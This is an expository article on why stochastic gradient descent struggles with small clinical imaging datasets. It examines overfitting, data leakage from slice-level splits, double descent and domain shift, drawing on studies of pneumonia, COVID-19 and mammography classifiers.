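# Why stochastic gradient descent struggles with small clinical imaging datasets

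## Training a network on a few dozen scans

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training neural networks, including those that detect disease in medical scans. It repeatedly makes small changes to the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error on a few training examples. SGD works well with plentiful examples, but hospitals often have only a few dozen labelled scans of a given disease, and a network that scores well on those scans often does badly on new patients. Stember and Shalu (2021), in *Deep Neuroevolution Squeezes More out of Small Neural Networks*, attributed much of this problem to SGD itself and proposed a substitute modelled on biological evolution. The alternative explanation is that a few dozen patients are too few for any training method to work reliably. Which explanation is right determines whether a hospital should change its algorithm or its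 data.

### From a scan to a prediction

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a category. A computer stores a greyscale scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. From this grid, the classifier calculates the probability that the patient has a disease, then returns "yes" if the probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5, and "no" otherwise.

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a primer for radiologists, explains how they work. The first layers slide small grids of numbers, typically three by three, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the grid by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. One grid might respond to vertical edges and another to outlines. Later layers combine these responses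 into more complex patterns, and the last layers convert the patterns into a probability for each category.

The numbers in the small grids and in the last layers are the network's weights. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them. Stember and Shalu counted about 140,000 weights in a network they considered small. The well-known networks they compared it with had 7 million to 138 million.

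Training also needs a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels that experts gave the scans. The common choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses.

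### One step of gradient descent

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To lower the loss, SGD moves every weight the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Back-propagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It is efficient because the calculation for one layer can reuse much of the work done for another (Maier, Syben and colleagues, 2018, *A Gentle Introduction to Deep Learning in Medical Image Processing*).

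Plain gradient descent computes the loss L over the whole training set before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it over a small random selection, called a mini-batch. Strictly, the name SGD refers to steps on a single example, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) treats the single-example and mini-batch versions as instances of one method, and radiologists generally use the name for the mini-batch version. The gradient from a mini-batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the full training set. Any one estimate may point somewhat the wrong way, but the average over many random mini-batches matches the full gradient.

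A network with a single weight, w, can illustrate a step of stochastic gradient descent numerically. Let x be the brightness of some region of the scan, and let the network's probability of disease be p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). For one patient, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is (p − y)x, where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Suppose a mini-batch contains two patients, one diseased with x = 2 and one healthy with x = 1, and w starts at 0.

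- Both probabilities are 0.5, and the average loss is 0.693.
- The derivatives are (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 for the diseased patient and (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5 for the healthy one, which average to −0.25.
- With a learning rate of 0.4, the new weight is 0 − 0.4 × (−0.25) = 0.1.
- The probabilities become 0.550 and 0.525, and the average loss falls to 0.671.

The step lowered the average loss even though the prediction for the healthy patient got slightly worse, because the prediction for the diseased patient improved by more. A step based on two other patients might have moved the weight in the opposite direction. When there are few patients, each one has a large influence on the weight's final value.

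*KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) defines an epoch as one pass through all the mini-batches, and training usually runs for many epochs. The number of epochs is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen outside the weight updates, as are the learning rate, the mini-batch size and the number of layers. The update rule does not determine their values, so somebody has to try several and compare the results.

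### Training, validation and test sets

An imaginary hospital has 100 labelled patients, 50 with the disease and 50 without. It puts 60 patients in a training set, 20 in a validation set and 20 in a test set, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients in each.

The hospital computes gradients only from the 60 training patients' scans. With mini-batches of ten, an epoch consists of six updates, so a run of 100 epochs makes 600 updates and uses each training patient 100 times. The hospital uses the validation patients to choose hyperparameters. For example, it might train one network at each of three learning rates and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on those 20 people. It uses the test patients only once, at the end, to evaluate the finished network.

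A second group must be held back for testing because the winning network won partly by happening to suit those particular 20 validation patients, so its validation score is likely to be too high. Yamashita and colleagues describe this as information about the validation set leaking into the model, even though no weights were fitted to that set. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise calls for a third set to estimate how well the chosen network will do. The word "validation" often causes confusion because in medicine it usually means checking a finished tool, which is what the test set is for. The reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) therefore discourages the word and suggests "tuning" for the choice of settings.

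Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training patients that do not hold for new patients from the same source. Suppose that, by chance, the 30 diseased patients in the training set have slightly larger heads than the 30 healthy ones. Using head size then helps lower the training loss, but a network that relies on it will make mistakes on the next 30 patients, among whom the coincidence is absent. Large networks have ample capacity to fit such coincidences. Maier and colleagues recall a theorem that even a single layer, given enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function. They add that the approximation holds only for the range of inputs covered in training, so future scans need to resemble past ones. The routine check for overfitting is to plot the training and validation losses during training and look for the point where they diverge.

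The generalisation gap measures the problem as the error on new patients minus the error on the training patients. In the notation of the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the risk R[f] = E[loss(f(X), Y)] is the expected loss of a network f on a patient drawn at random from the population, with scan X and label Y. The empirical risk R_S[f] is the average loss on the training sample S, and the gap is R[f] − R_S[f]. Nobody can compute R[f] exactly because it covers patients who have not yet had a scan, so the hospital must estimate it from the test set.

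The goal is a low error on new patients, which a small gap doesn't guarantee. If one network gets all 60 training patients right and 4 of the 20 test patients wrong, its estimated gap is 20 percentage points. Another might get 15 of the 60 and 5 of the 20 wrong, which is a 25% error rate on both sets and a gap of zero, but on this evidence it is less accurate on new patients. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, notes that the best deep networks often do far better on their training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only insofar as it prevents a lower error on new cases.

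### Why clinical datasets are small

Some diseases affect few patients. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer that usually begins in or near the adrenal glands, accounts for roughly 500 new cases a year, according to *Deep neuroevolution for limited, heterogeneous data* (Purkayastha, Shalu and colleagues, 2022). One study cited in the paper put the incidence of spread to the central nervous system at 6.3%. To train a network to recognise neuroblastoma brain metastases, the team assembled 60 images at a specialist cancer centre in New York, including 22 from other institutions.

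Labels are the next constraint. Low-paid crowd workers could label ImageNet, the photograph collection on which much of computer vision was built, because recognising everyday things such as dogs takes no special training. For most medical tasks, the standard is a reading by a highly qualified radiologist. Kiryati and Landau (2021) write in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research* that a collaborating expert usually has to obtain regulatory approval for a single clinical image, find it in an archive, interpret it and remove the identifying details. *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence* notes that for rare genetic diseases, both cases and people trained to recognise them are scarce.

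Pooling data between hospitals would help, but privacy rules and institutional policies make this difficult. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 325 studies of these rare tumours. Of those studies, 190 used data from a single centre, and only five made their data available. The review found two open datasets in the field, with 51 and 564 patients.

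Datasets have still grown. Kiryati and Landau counted the people whose scans were used in papers at MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, and found a median of 55.5 for MRI and 36 for CT in 2015–2018, about twice the figures for the preceding four years. In *Overlooked and underpowered*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 116 studies published in 2023 in radiomics, which builds predictions from measured features of an image. They found a median of 223 patients in total and 150 for training, but they excluded work that used only deep learning, so the figures are an indirect guide to neural networks. Even at that size, 104 of the 116 training sets were smaller than the minimum required by a set of published statistical criteria. The imaginary hospital, with 100 patients, would be in the smallest quarter of these studies.

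### Why the patient is the unit that counts

Many datasets look much bigger than this because their owners count images rather than patients. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera that takes 50,000 to 60,000 pictures on its way through the gut. Sahafi, Koulaouzidis and Naemi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Wireless Capsule Endoscopy*, found a median of 17,640 images among the studies that reported an image count, and a median of 174 patients among the fewer studies that reported a patient count. For surgical video, *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* gives medians of 3,600 frames and 40 patients.

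The extra images add less information than their number suggests. Neighbouring slices of one MRI scan show the same anatomy and the same stage of disease, recorded by the same machine on the same day, so a network can learn a good deal about that person from them but very little about how the disease varies between people. If each of the hospital's 100 patients contributes 30 slices, the hospital has 3,000 images, but its training set still contains only 60 people.

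Counting images as samples inflates test scores when researchers also split the data by image, because slices from one person then land in both the training set and the test set. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) tested this on brain scans of 200 people. They randomly labelled each person "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", so the scans held no information about the labels. Their networks scored about 50%, the level of chance, when the data was split by person, but about 95% when it was split by slice. The networks could only have reached 95% by matching test slices to training slices of the same person.

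The same team found that splitting by slice inflates accuracy more when the dataset is small. With the true labels and all 200 people, accuracy was 66% to 69% when they split the data by person and 94% to 99% when they split it by slice. With only 34 people, accuracy fell to between 54% and 57% with the split by person but was about 99% with the split by slice.

Tejani and colleagues advise researchers to keep the training and test sets separate "at the patient level or higher", so that all of one person's images stay together. It is hard to tell how many studies do this. In a 2026 review of Alzheimer's research, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of the studies fed their models slices or patches of scans, and few of those that used convolutional networks reported splitting the data by person. For this reason alone, very high accuracies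 from small cohorts deserve some suspicion.

### The three charges against gradient descent

In a 2021 paper, Stember, of the radiology department at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and Shalu, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, studied the fairly simple task of distinguishing four kinds of MRI image that differ in their contrast settings, using 80 training images from 20 patients. In the introduction, they make a general case against SGD in radiology.

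Stember and Shalu begin from the fact that every training set is finite. The training data, they write, "inevitably bias the resulting network". They picture the loss as a surface over all possible weight settings, with the best network at its lowest point. Knowing the true surface would in theory take infinite data. A radiology dataset gives only an approximation of it, which SGD descends. "Bias" here seems to cover anything that moves the weights away from where unlimited data would have put them, whether by chance in who was scanned or through something systematic about the hospital.

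Stember and Shalu treat overfitting as another name for severe data bias, and say that SGD predisposes a network to it when the training set is small. They also criticize how SGD searches, saying it "assumes a convex, non-noisy feature space". A convex surface is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is also the lowest point. The loss surface of a neural network has many hollows, or local optima, which Stember and Shalu call "traps". According to them, the weights often get stuck heading for a local optimum when a better one lies elsewhere, and SGD never quite reaches even the local one. Their 2021 paper does not explicitly link trapping to overfitting. A year later, Purkayastha and colleagues, including both men, gave SGD's tendency to become trapped in a local minimum as part of the reason it overfits small datasets.

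The remaining criticism is that SGD needs tuning. It depends on hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and above all the training time, which researchers commonly limit to prevent overfitting. Choosing these values normally takes a validation set, and Stember and Shalu hold that for clinical use it is "preferable not to require a validation set". Their reason is that they want a network to keep learning in the clinic, regulators permitting, and to adapt to new scanners and tasks, not that the 20 validation patients would be better used in training. Continuous learning of this kind has no clear starting time, so researchers can't sensibly fix its length in advance. Stember and Shalu also expect trouble whenever the images change, for instance when a network moves to a hospital whose machines have slightly different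 settings, because the loss surface changes too and the gradients that suited the old one probably suit the new one poorly.

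## How a small sample misleads any learner

Stember and Shalu are right that a finite training set misleads a network. Every training method, including the evolutionary one they propose, has this problem because it chooses a network by its score on a limited group of patients.

### Why the training error is too low

If we choose a network f before seeing the data, its empirical risk on the training patients, R_S[f], may be higher or lower than its population risk, R[f], but the two are equal on average across samples. Training makes the empirical risk too low on average because it selects the network for its low risk on those same patients.

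A short proof makes this exact. Among all the networks that a given design can produce, let f* have the lowest population risk and let f̂ have the lowest empirical risk. Averaged over possible training sets,

E[R_S[f̂]] ≤ E[R_S[f*]] = R[f*] ≤ E[R[f̂]]

The first step holds because no network has a lower training error than f̂. The equality holds because f* does not depend on the sample, and the last step holds because no network has a lower population risk than f*. So on average, the training error of f̂ is at most the best error this design could achieve on new patients, and its actual error on new patients is at least that high. The proof does not depend on how the hospital found f̂.

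The statistician Bradley Efron called this shortfall "optimism", as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts, and there is a formula for its size. Suppose each patient's label yᵢ is a number, such as a severity score, made up of a part that the scan determines and random noise with variance σ². Training produces a fitted value ŷᵢ for each patient. Now imagine giving the same n patients fresh labels with new noise. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, state how much higher the average squared error will be on the fresh labels than on the training labels:

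optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

The covariance measures how closely the fitted value follows the noise in that patient's label. The formula comes from expanding both squared errors and subtracting one from the other. The y² and ŷ² terms have the same expected value in both, so they cancel. The remaining terms differ by twice the covariance, because the training label helped to determine the fitted value and the fresh label did not. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the formula requires no assumptions about the fitting procedure. It also covers yes/no diagnoses coded as 1 and 0, since the squared error is then the error rate.

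For least squares, which fits a weighted sum of d features by minimising the squared error, the optimism is 2dσ²/n. If the true relationship is linear, with n = 80 patients, d = 20 features and noise variance σ² = 1, the expected training error is (1 − 20/80) × 1 = 0.75. The optimism is 2 × 20/80 = 0.5, so the expected error on fresh labels is 1.25. Even a perfect rule would have an expected error of 1, because it can't predict the noise.

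Patients who are new to the hospital bring new scans as well as new labels, which makes matters worse. When the features follow a normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani's results give an expected error of 1.34 on new patients. The same formulas, still with 20 features, give these values for other sample sizes:

| Training patients | Training error | Fresh labels, same patients | New patients |
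|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.053 |
| 80 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.339 |
| 160 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.144 |
| 800 | 0.975 | 1.025 | 1.026 |

Least squares has a single best solution here, which ordinary algebra gives exactly, so none of these errors can come from a search that got stuck in a local optimum.

The choice of method can still matter, because some methods fit the noise more closely than others. It makes no difference among methods that fit every training label exactly, because each covariance then equals σ² and the optimism is 2σ². If the scan leaves no doubt about the label, σ² and this kind of optimism are both zero, so any remaining gap comes from the new scans. Stember and Shalu's task, telling MRI contrast settings apart, is probably close to that case.

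### Markers that fit by chance

A network can compute an enormous number of features from a scan, such as whether a particular pixel, or combination of pixels, is brighter than some level. Most have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose that an irrelevant feature is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, independently for each patient. With 20 patients, it matches all 20 labels with probability 2⁻²⁰ and reverses all 20 with the same probability. The network can flip a reversed feature and use it just as well, so the probability that an irrelevant feature perfectly predicts the labels is 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. Among a million such features, about two will do so on average.

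With 40 patients, the probability of a perfect match or reversal falls to 2⁻³⁹, and the expected number of such features among a million is about 0.000002. Near matches are more common. With 20 patients, about 400 of the million features would match or reverse at least 18 of the labels, but with 40 patients, the expected number that reach the same 90% is about 0.2.

Now suppose that a genuine sign of the disease gives the right answer for 18 of the 20 patients. The two false markers have higher training scores, and hundreds of others score at least as high as the genuine sign. Ranking networks only by their scores on these patients therefore provides no basis for choosing the genuine sign.

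How widely a method searches for features therefore matters, as well as how many it uses. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two ways of building a linear rule from a few features. Best subset selection tries every combination and keeps the one that fits best, while the lasso adds a penalty that shrinks the weights. When both select the same number of features on average, training error generally understates the error on new data by much more for best subset selection than for the lasso.

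A network can fit the labels by combining several features, even if no single feature matches them. If patient A has feature values (2, 1) and patient B has (1, 2), a linear rule with weights 2/3 and −1/3 outputs 1 for A and 0 for B. Swapping the weights gives 0 and 1, setting both to 1/3 gives 1 and 1, and setting both to zero gives 0 and 0. The rule can therefore reproduce every possible labelling of the two patients.

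Fitting a linear rule exactly to n patients means solving n equations, one per patient, in d unknown weights, one per feature. If d is at least n, and no patient's features are a weighted sum of the other patients' features, a solution exists whatever the labels are. With 20 patients and 20 features, a linear rule can then fit all 1,048,576 possible sets of yes/no labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels are related to the scans.

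A neural network can also fit any set of labels if it has enough weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that 2n + d weights are enough for a two-layer network to do this on n examples with d features. For 60 scans of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 10,120 weights, far fewer than the 140,000 in Stember and Shalu's small network.

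### Three things called bias

Stember and Shalu's word "bias" covers three different problems, and they have different remedies.

Sampling error is the chance difference between the patients in the sample and the population. It produced both the false markers and the larger heads of the imaginary hospital's diseased patients. Statisticians define bias as the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance as the scatter of the predictions around that average. They would mostly call the network's result variance, because another draw of patients would have misled it in another direction. In the least-squares example with 80 patients, the bias is zero and the whole excess of 0.25 on fresh labels is variance, which shrinks with more patients.

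Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the patients in the training set and those the network will be used on. If a hospital has scanned only adults, scanning ten times as many adults will still provide no data on children. The calculations above do not account for this bias, because they assume that training patients and future patients come from the same population. Shortcuts, such as a scanner's mark that accompanies the disease at one hospital, are usually a form of dataset bias too, since adding more patients from that hospital only strengthens the association.

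Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner uses to derive a general rule from examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that in neural networks these assumptions are often implicit in choices such as the architecture, and that the optimiser can add its own. A learner needs such assumptions to make any prediction, because countless rules fit any finite set of scans but give different results for the next patient. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) take the lesson of the "no-free-lunch" theorems to be that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that suit some problems and not others.

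These assumptions matter most when data is scarce, because they determine whatever the examples leave open. D'Souza, Huang and Yeh (2020), in *Structural Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained thousands of network structures on small samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best structure improved accuracy over a randomly chosen one by 28% with 100 images and by 13% with 1,000.

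Changing the optimiser cannot make the sample more representative, but it can change the inductive bias. SGD could therefore do worse than another method on small datasets if its bias suited them less well. Peleg and Hein (2024) measured this bias in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used SGD to train 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They then drew weights at random and kept 2,000 networks that also classified all 16 correctly. On new images, the SGD networks averaged 96.3% accuracy and the random networks 82.8%.

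Both groups had the same architecture and a perfect training score, so the difference came from SGD. That difference depended on sensible starting weights, and with a poor choice SGD averaged only 83.6%. Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD and left those of random sampling mostly unchanged, while making them deeper hurt both. The experiment counts against the idea that SGD is especially prone to overfit when examples are few. It does not show that SGD would beat evolution in a hospital, because telling two digits apart is far easier than reading a scan, and evolution is a better search method than blind sampling.

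### How much data is enough

Stember and Shalu are right that knowing the loss surface exactly would take infinite data, but a hospital only needs a network that is accurate enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the classical result that if the set of possible rules has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, then for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, some finite sample is large enough.

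Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a bound that puts numbers on this. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R[f] ≤ R_S[f] + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here P(f) is the weight somebody gives rule f before seeing the data, and the weights of all the rules add up to 1. The chance-marker example has two million rules, because a hospital can read each of the million markers as it stands or in reverse. If every rule has equal weight and δ is 0.05, the margin with 20 patients is 66 percentage points. That is too wide to guarantee anything, and two worthless markers will typically fit all 20 patients. The margin shrinks toward zero as patients are added, but no finite number of patients makes it zero. A margin of 10 points takes about 880 patients, 5 points about 3,500, and 1 point about 87,500.

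These guarantees cover the worst case, and real results are often much better. D'souza and colleagues reached 91% accuracy on the ten digits using 500 images, including those set aside for validation, and 94% on a set of microscope images using 3,300. Stember and Shalu also trained a comparison network with SGD on the same 20 patients, and its test accuracy stayed in the upper 90s. The task was easy, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a small training set necessarily makes an SGD-trained network severely biased.

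### Why counting weights does not settle the matter

In the least-squares table, errors grow quickly as the number of patients falls towards the number of features. Zhang and colleagues showed why we can't infer from this that a neural network will perform badly just because it has far more weights than training images. Stember and Shalu's network, for example, has 1,750 weights per training image.

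"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" compares networks trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, with the same networks trained on random labels. With the true labels, and without weight decay or altered copies of the images to limit overfitting, a network with about 1.65 million weights classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. With random labels, it memorised the training images and again scored 100% on them, but it scored only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. The generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, rose from 14 to 90 percentage points, although the network, optimiser and hyperparameters were the same in both runs. The increase came from the labels, which had a learnable relation to the images only in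 the first run, so neither the number of weights nor the use of SGD can explain it.

A model with few weights can still overfit a small sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number, α. Any number of points can be placed so that, for every pattern of positive and negative labels, some value of α produces that pattern.

As a model gains weights, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again. The first fall and the rise form the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks, as the model picks up real patterns and then starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error falls again beyond a certain model size, and named this pattern double descent. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 digit images with a growing number of random features.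 Test error peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every image, and the model at that size had no predictive ability. With more features, the error dropped below its lowest point before the peak.

Belkin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. When a model has barely enough features, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it may need huge weights that make the curve swing wildly between the examples. With many more features, many settings fit, and training can reach one with small weights and a smoother curve. In a demonstration with ten data points, the measure of weight size fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD starting from zero automatically ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights.

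Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives a formula for a simple case, with d features that are independent of one another and fewer than d samples. The expected error above the unavoidable noise is approximately

(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n)

where ‖β‖ is the length of the list of true weights. The first term is the part of the signal that the samples have not yet revealed, and the second is the damage from fitting noise. With Nakkiran's values of d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the error is 0.19 with 900 samples but 1.00 with 990. A rule that ignored the features altogether would also score 1.00, so the 90 extra samples have wiped out everything the model had learned. Past the peak the error falls again, to about 0.01 with 2,000 samples.

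Double descent is not a reason for a hospital to leave patients out of its dataset. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), extra data has hurt neural networks only when they were medium-sized and trained for a fixed, large number of epochs, and the effect did not appear with early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also describes double descent as having limited practical relevance. However, *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that label errors raise the peak in test error, which could matter for diagnoses on which experts disagree.

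Nakkiran's formula gives an error of 0.94 for 60 patients and 1,000 features, and fitting noise accounts for less than 0.001 of it. The model is nearly useless because 60 patients reveal only 6% of the signal, even though it has hardly overfitted in the usual sense. Real scans are easier to learn from than this example, which assumes that the signal is equally likely to lie in any direction. But changing the optimiser would only change the model's estimate of the rest of the signal, because no optimiser can recover information that the sample lacks.

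Researchers have since looked for a better measure of complexity than the number of weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a whole training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This depends on the training time as well as the network. Patil and colleagues devised a measure based on a model's error on new cases. In their example with 100 samples, this measure fell as the number of features grew past 100, and the model that predicted best had fairly low complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) similarly found that bigger neural networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images.

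Wilson argues that none of this is mysterious or peculiar to neural networks. A flexible model can do well if it also favours simple solutions, and his bound reflects this by giving more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. For a hospital with 60 training patients and a network that fits all 60 perfectly, the bound guarantees an error below 50%, with 95% confidence, only if the network can be described in 38 bits or fewer, which is less than five characters of ordinary text. Storing 140,000 weights in the usual format takes about 4.5 million bits, and no plausible compression would reduce that to 38.

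Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a network can do well without such a guarantee. They also dispute how much simplicity explains, since they know of no theorem showing that simpler individual networks generalise better. A preference for small weights or smooth functions helps only if the problem has that kind of solution. Zhang and colleagues had already found a counterexample to the simplest version of the idea. Preprocessing the digit images raised the size of the smallest exact fit from about 220 to 390, yet halved the test error.

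*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory of double descent in deep networks, but that whether fitting the training data perfectly does harm depends critically on the sample size and on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A hospital with a few dozen patients and a faint sign of disease is at a disadvantage on both counts, however many weights its network has.

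## Checking what the scans reveal besides the disease

A network can avoid overfitting, score well on held-out patients at its own hospital and still do badly at another one. Let P be the population that supplied the training patients and Q the patients at the other hospital. The network's error there is

R_Q[f] = R_S[f] + (R_P[f] − R_S[f]) + (R_Q[f] − R_P[f])

R_S[f] is the training error, and R_P[f] − R_S[f] is the generalisation gap. The remaining difference, R_Q[f] − R_P[f], comes from domain shift, a systematic difference between the data a network is used on and the data it was trained on. A held-out test set from the first hospital can't reveal this shift, because its patients also come from P.

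### Where the differences come from

Equipment is the most obvious source of differences between scans besides the disease. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues explain in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) that mammography detectors from Hologic and Siemens have pixels 70 micrometres wide, while those from General Electric (GE) have pixels 100 micrometres wide. Each manufacturer also processes the images in its own way before a radiologist sees them.

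Hospitals also see different mixes of patients, and doctors decide whom to scan and how. Portable X-ray machines go to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the look of a portable scan is a clue to how ill the patient is. Labels vary too, since one hospital may count a scan as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and another may count only the definite cases. Groups with few patients in the training set have little influence on the weights, so a network can do badly on them without much effect on its average score.

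Any of these differences can be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Another illness can also be a shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) suggests that networks trained to report many findings at once may predict one finding from another that often accompanies it.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They used SGD to train networks on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing. They took the usual precautions against overfitting, including weight decay and early stopping, and reported results only for held-out patients.

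They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training scans | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
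| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but that could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia.

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test patients from both hospitals, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far above its AUC at either hospital separately. This happened because the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and only 1.2% at NIH. In nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861.

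A network trained to recognise which hospital a scan came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the hospital.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and the two departments had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

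### COVID-19 and the origin of the picture

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case, in which developers of several early COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive scans from one collection and all their negative scans from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 radiographs, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH radiographs without COVID-19. Any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the label.

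*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a fuller account, reports that the network's AUC was 0.992 on held-out scans from the same collections and 0.76 on scans from Spain. The team had expected better from a second dataset, whose positive and negative scans both came from the Valencia region, but the AUC of a network trained on it fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

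Editing the images confirmed one of the shortcuts. Radiographs carry a small marker that identifies the left or right side of the body. When DeGrave and colleagues replaced the marker on a COVID-negative scan with one from a COVID-positive scan, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Only about 4 in 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised the odds by more. This test used one pair of scans, but they report the same pattern when they repeated it on a random sample.

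DeGrave and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on features from a network trained on photographs, and its performance dropped at least as much on outside scans. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so its drop can't be explained by local optima, which Stember and Shalu claim trap SGD.

### Losses in recent studies

Hickman and colleagues measured how much a network's performance can fall when the scanner changes. They trained networks to pick out the quarter of women with the densest breast tissue, each using mammograms from 2,169 women. The network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The one trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images and between 0.63 and 0.68 on other manufacturers' images.

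Five more networks, each trained on different Hologic patients, scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test set, so chance differences between training sets are unlikely to explain the losses. The cause could be the detectors or the image processing. For Siemens, differences between the patients may also have contributed, since the women scanned on its machines were older and had denser breasts.

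A model can perform better at a new hospital than on scans from its training source. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on NIH radiographs and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings each outside site shared with NIH, its AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH scans to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They think the rise reflects cleaner labels, because panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi scans, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

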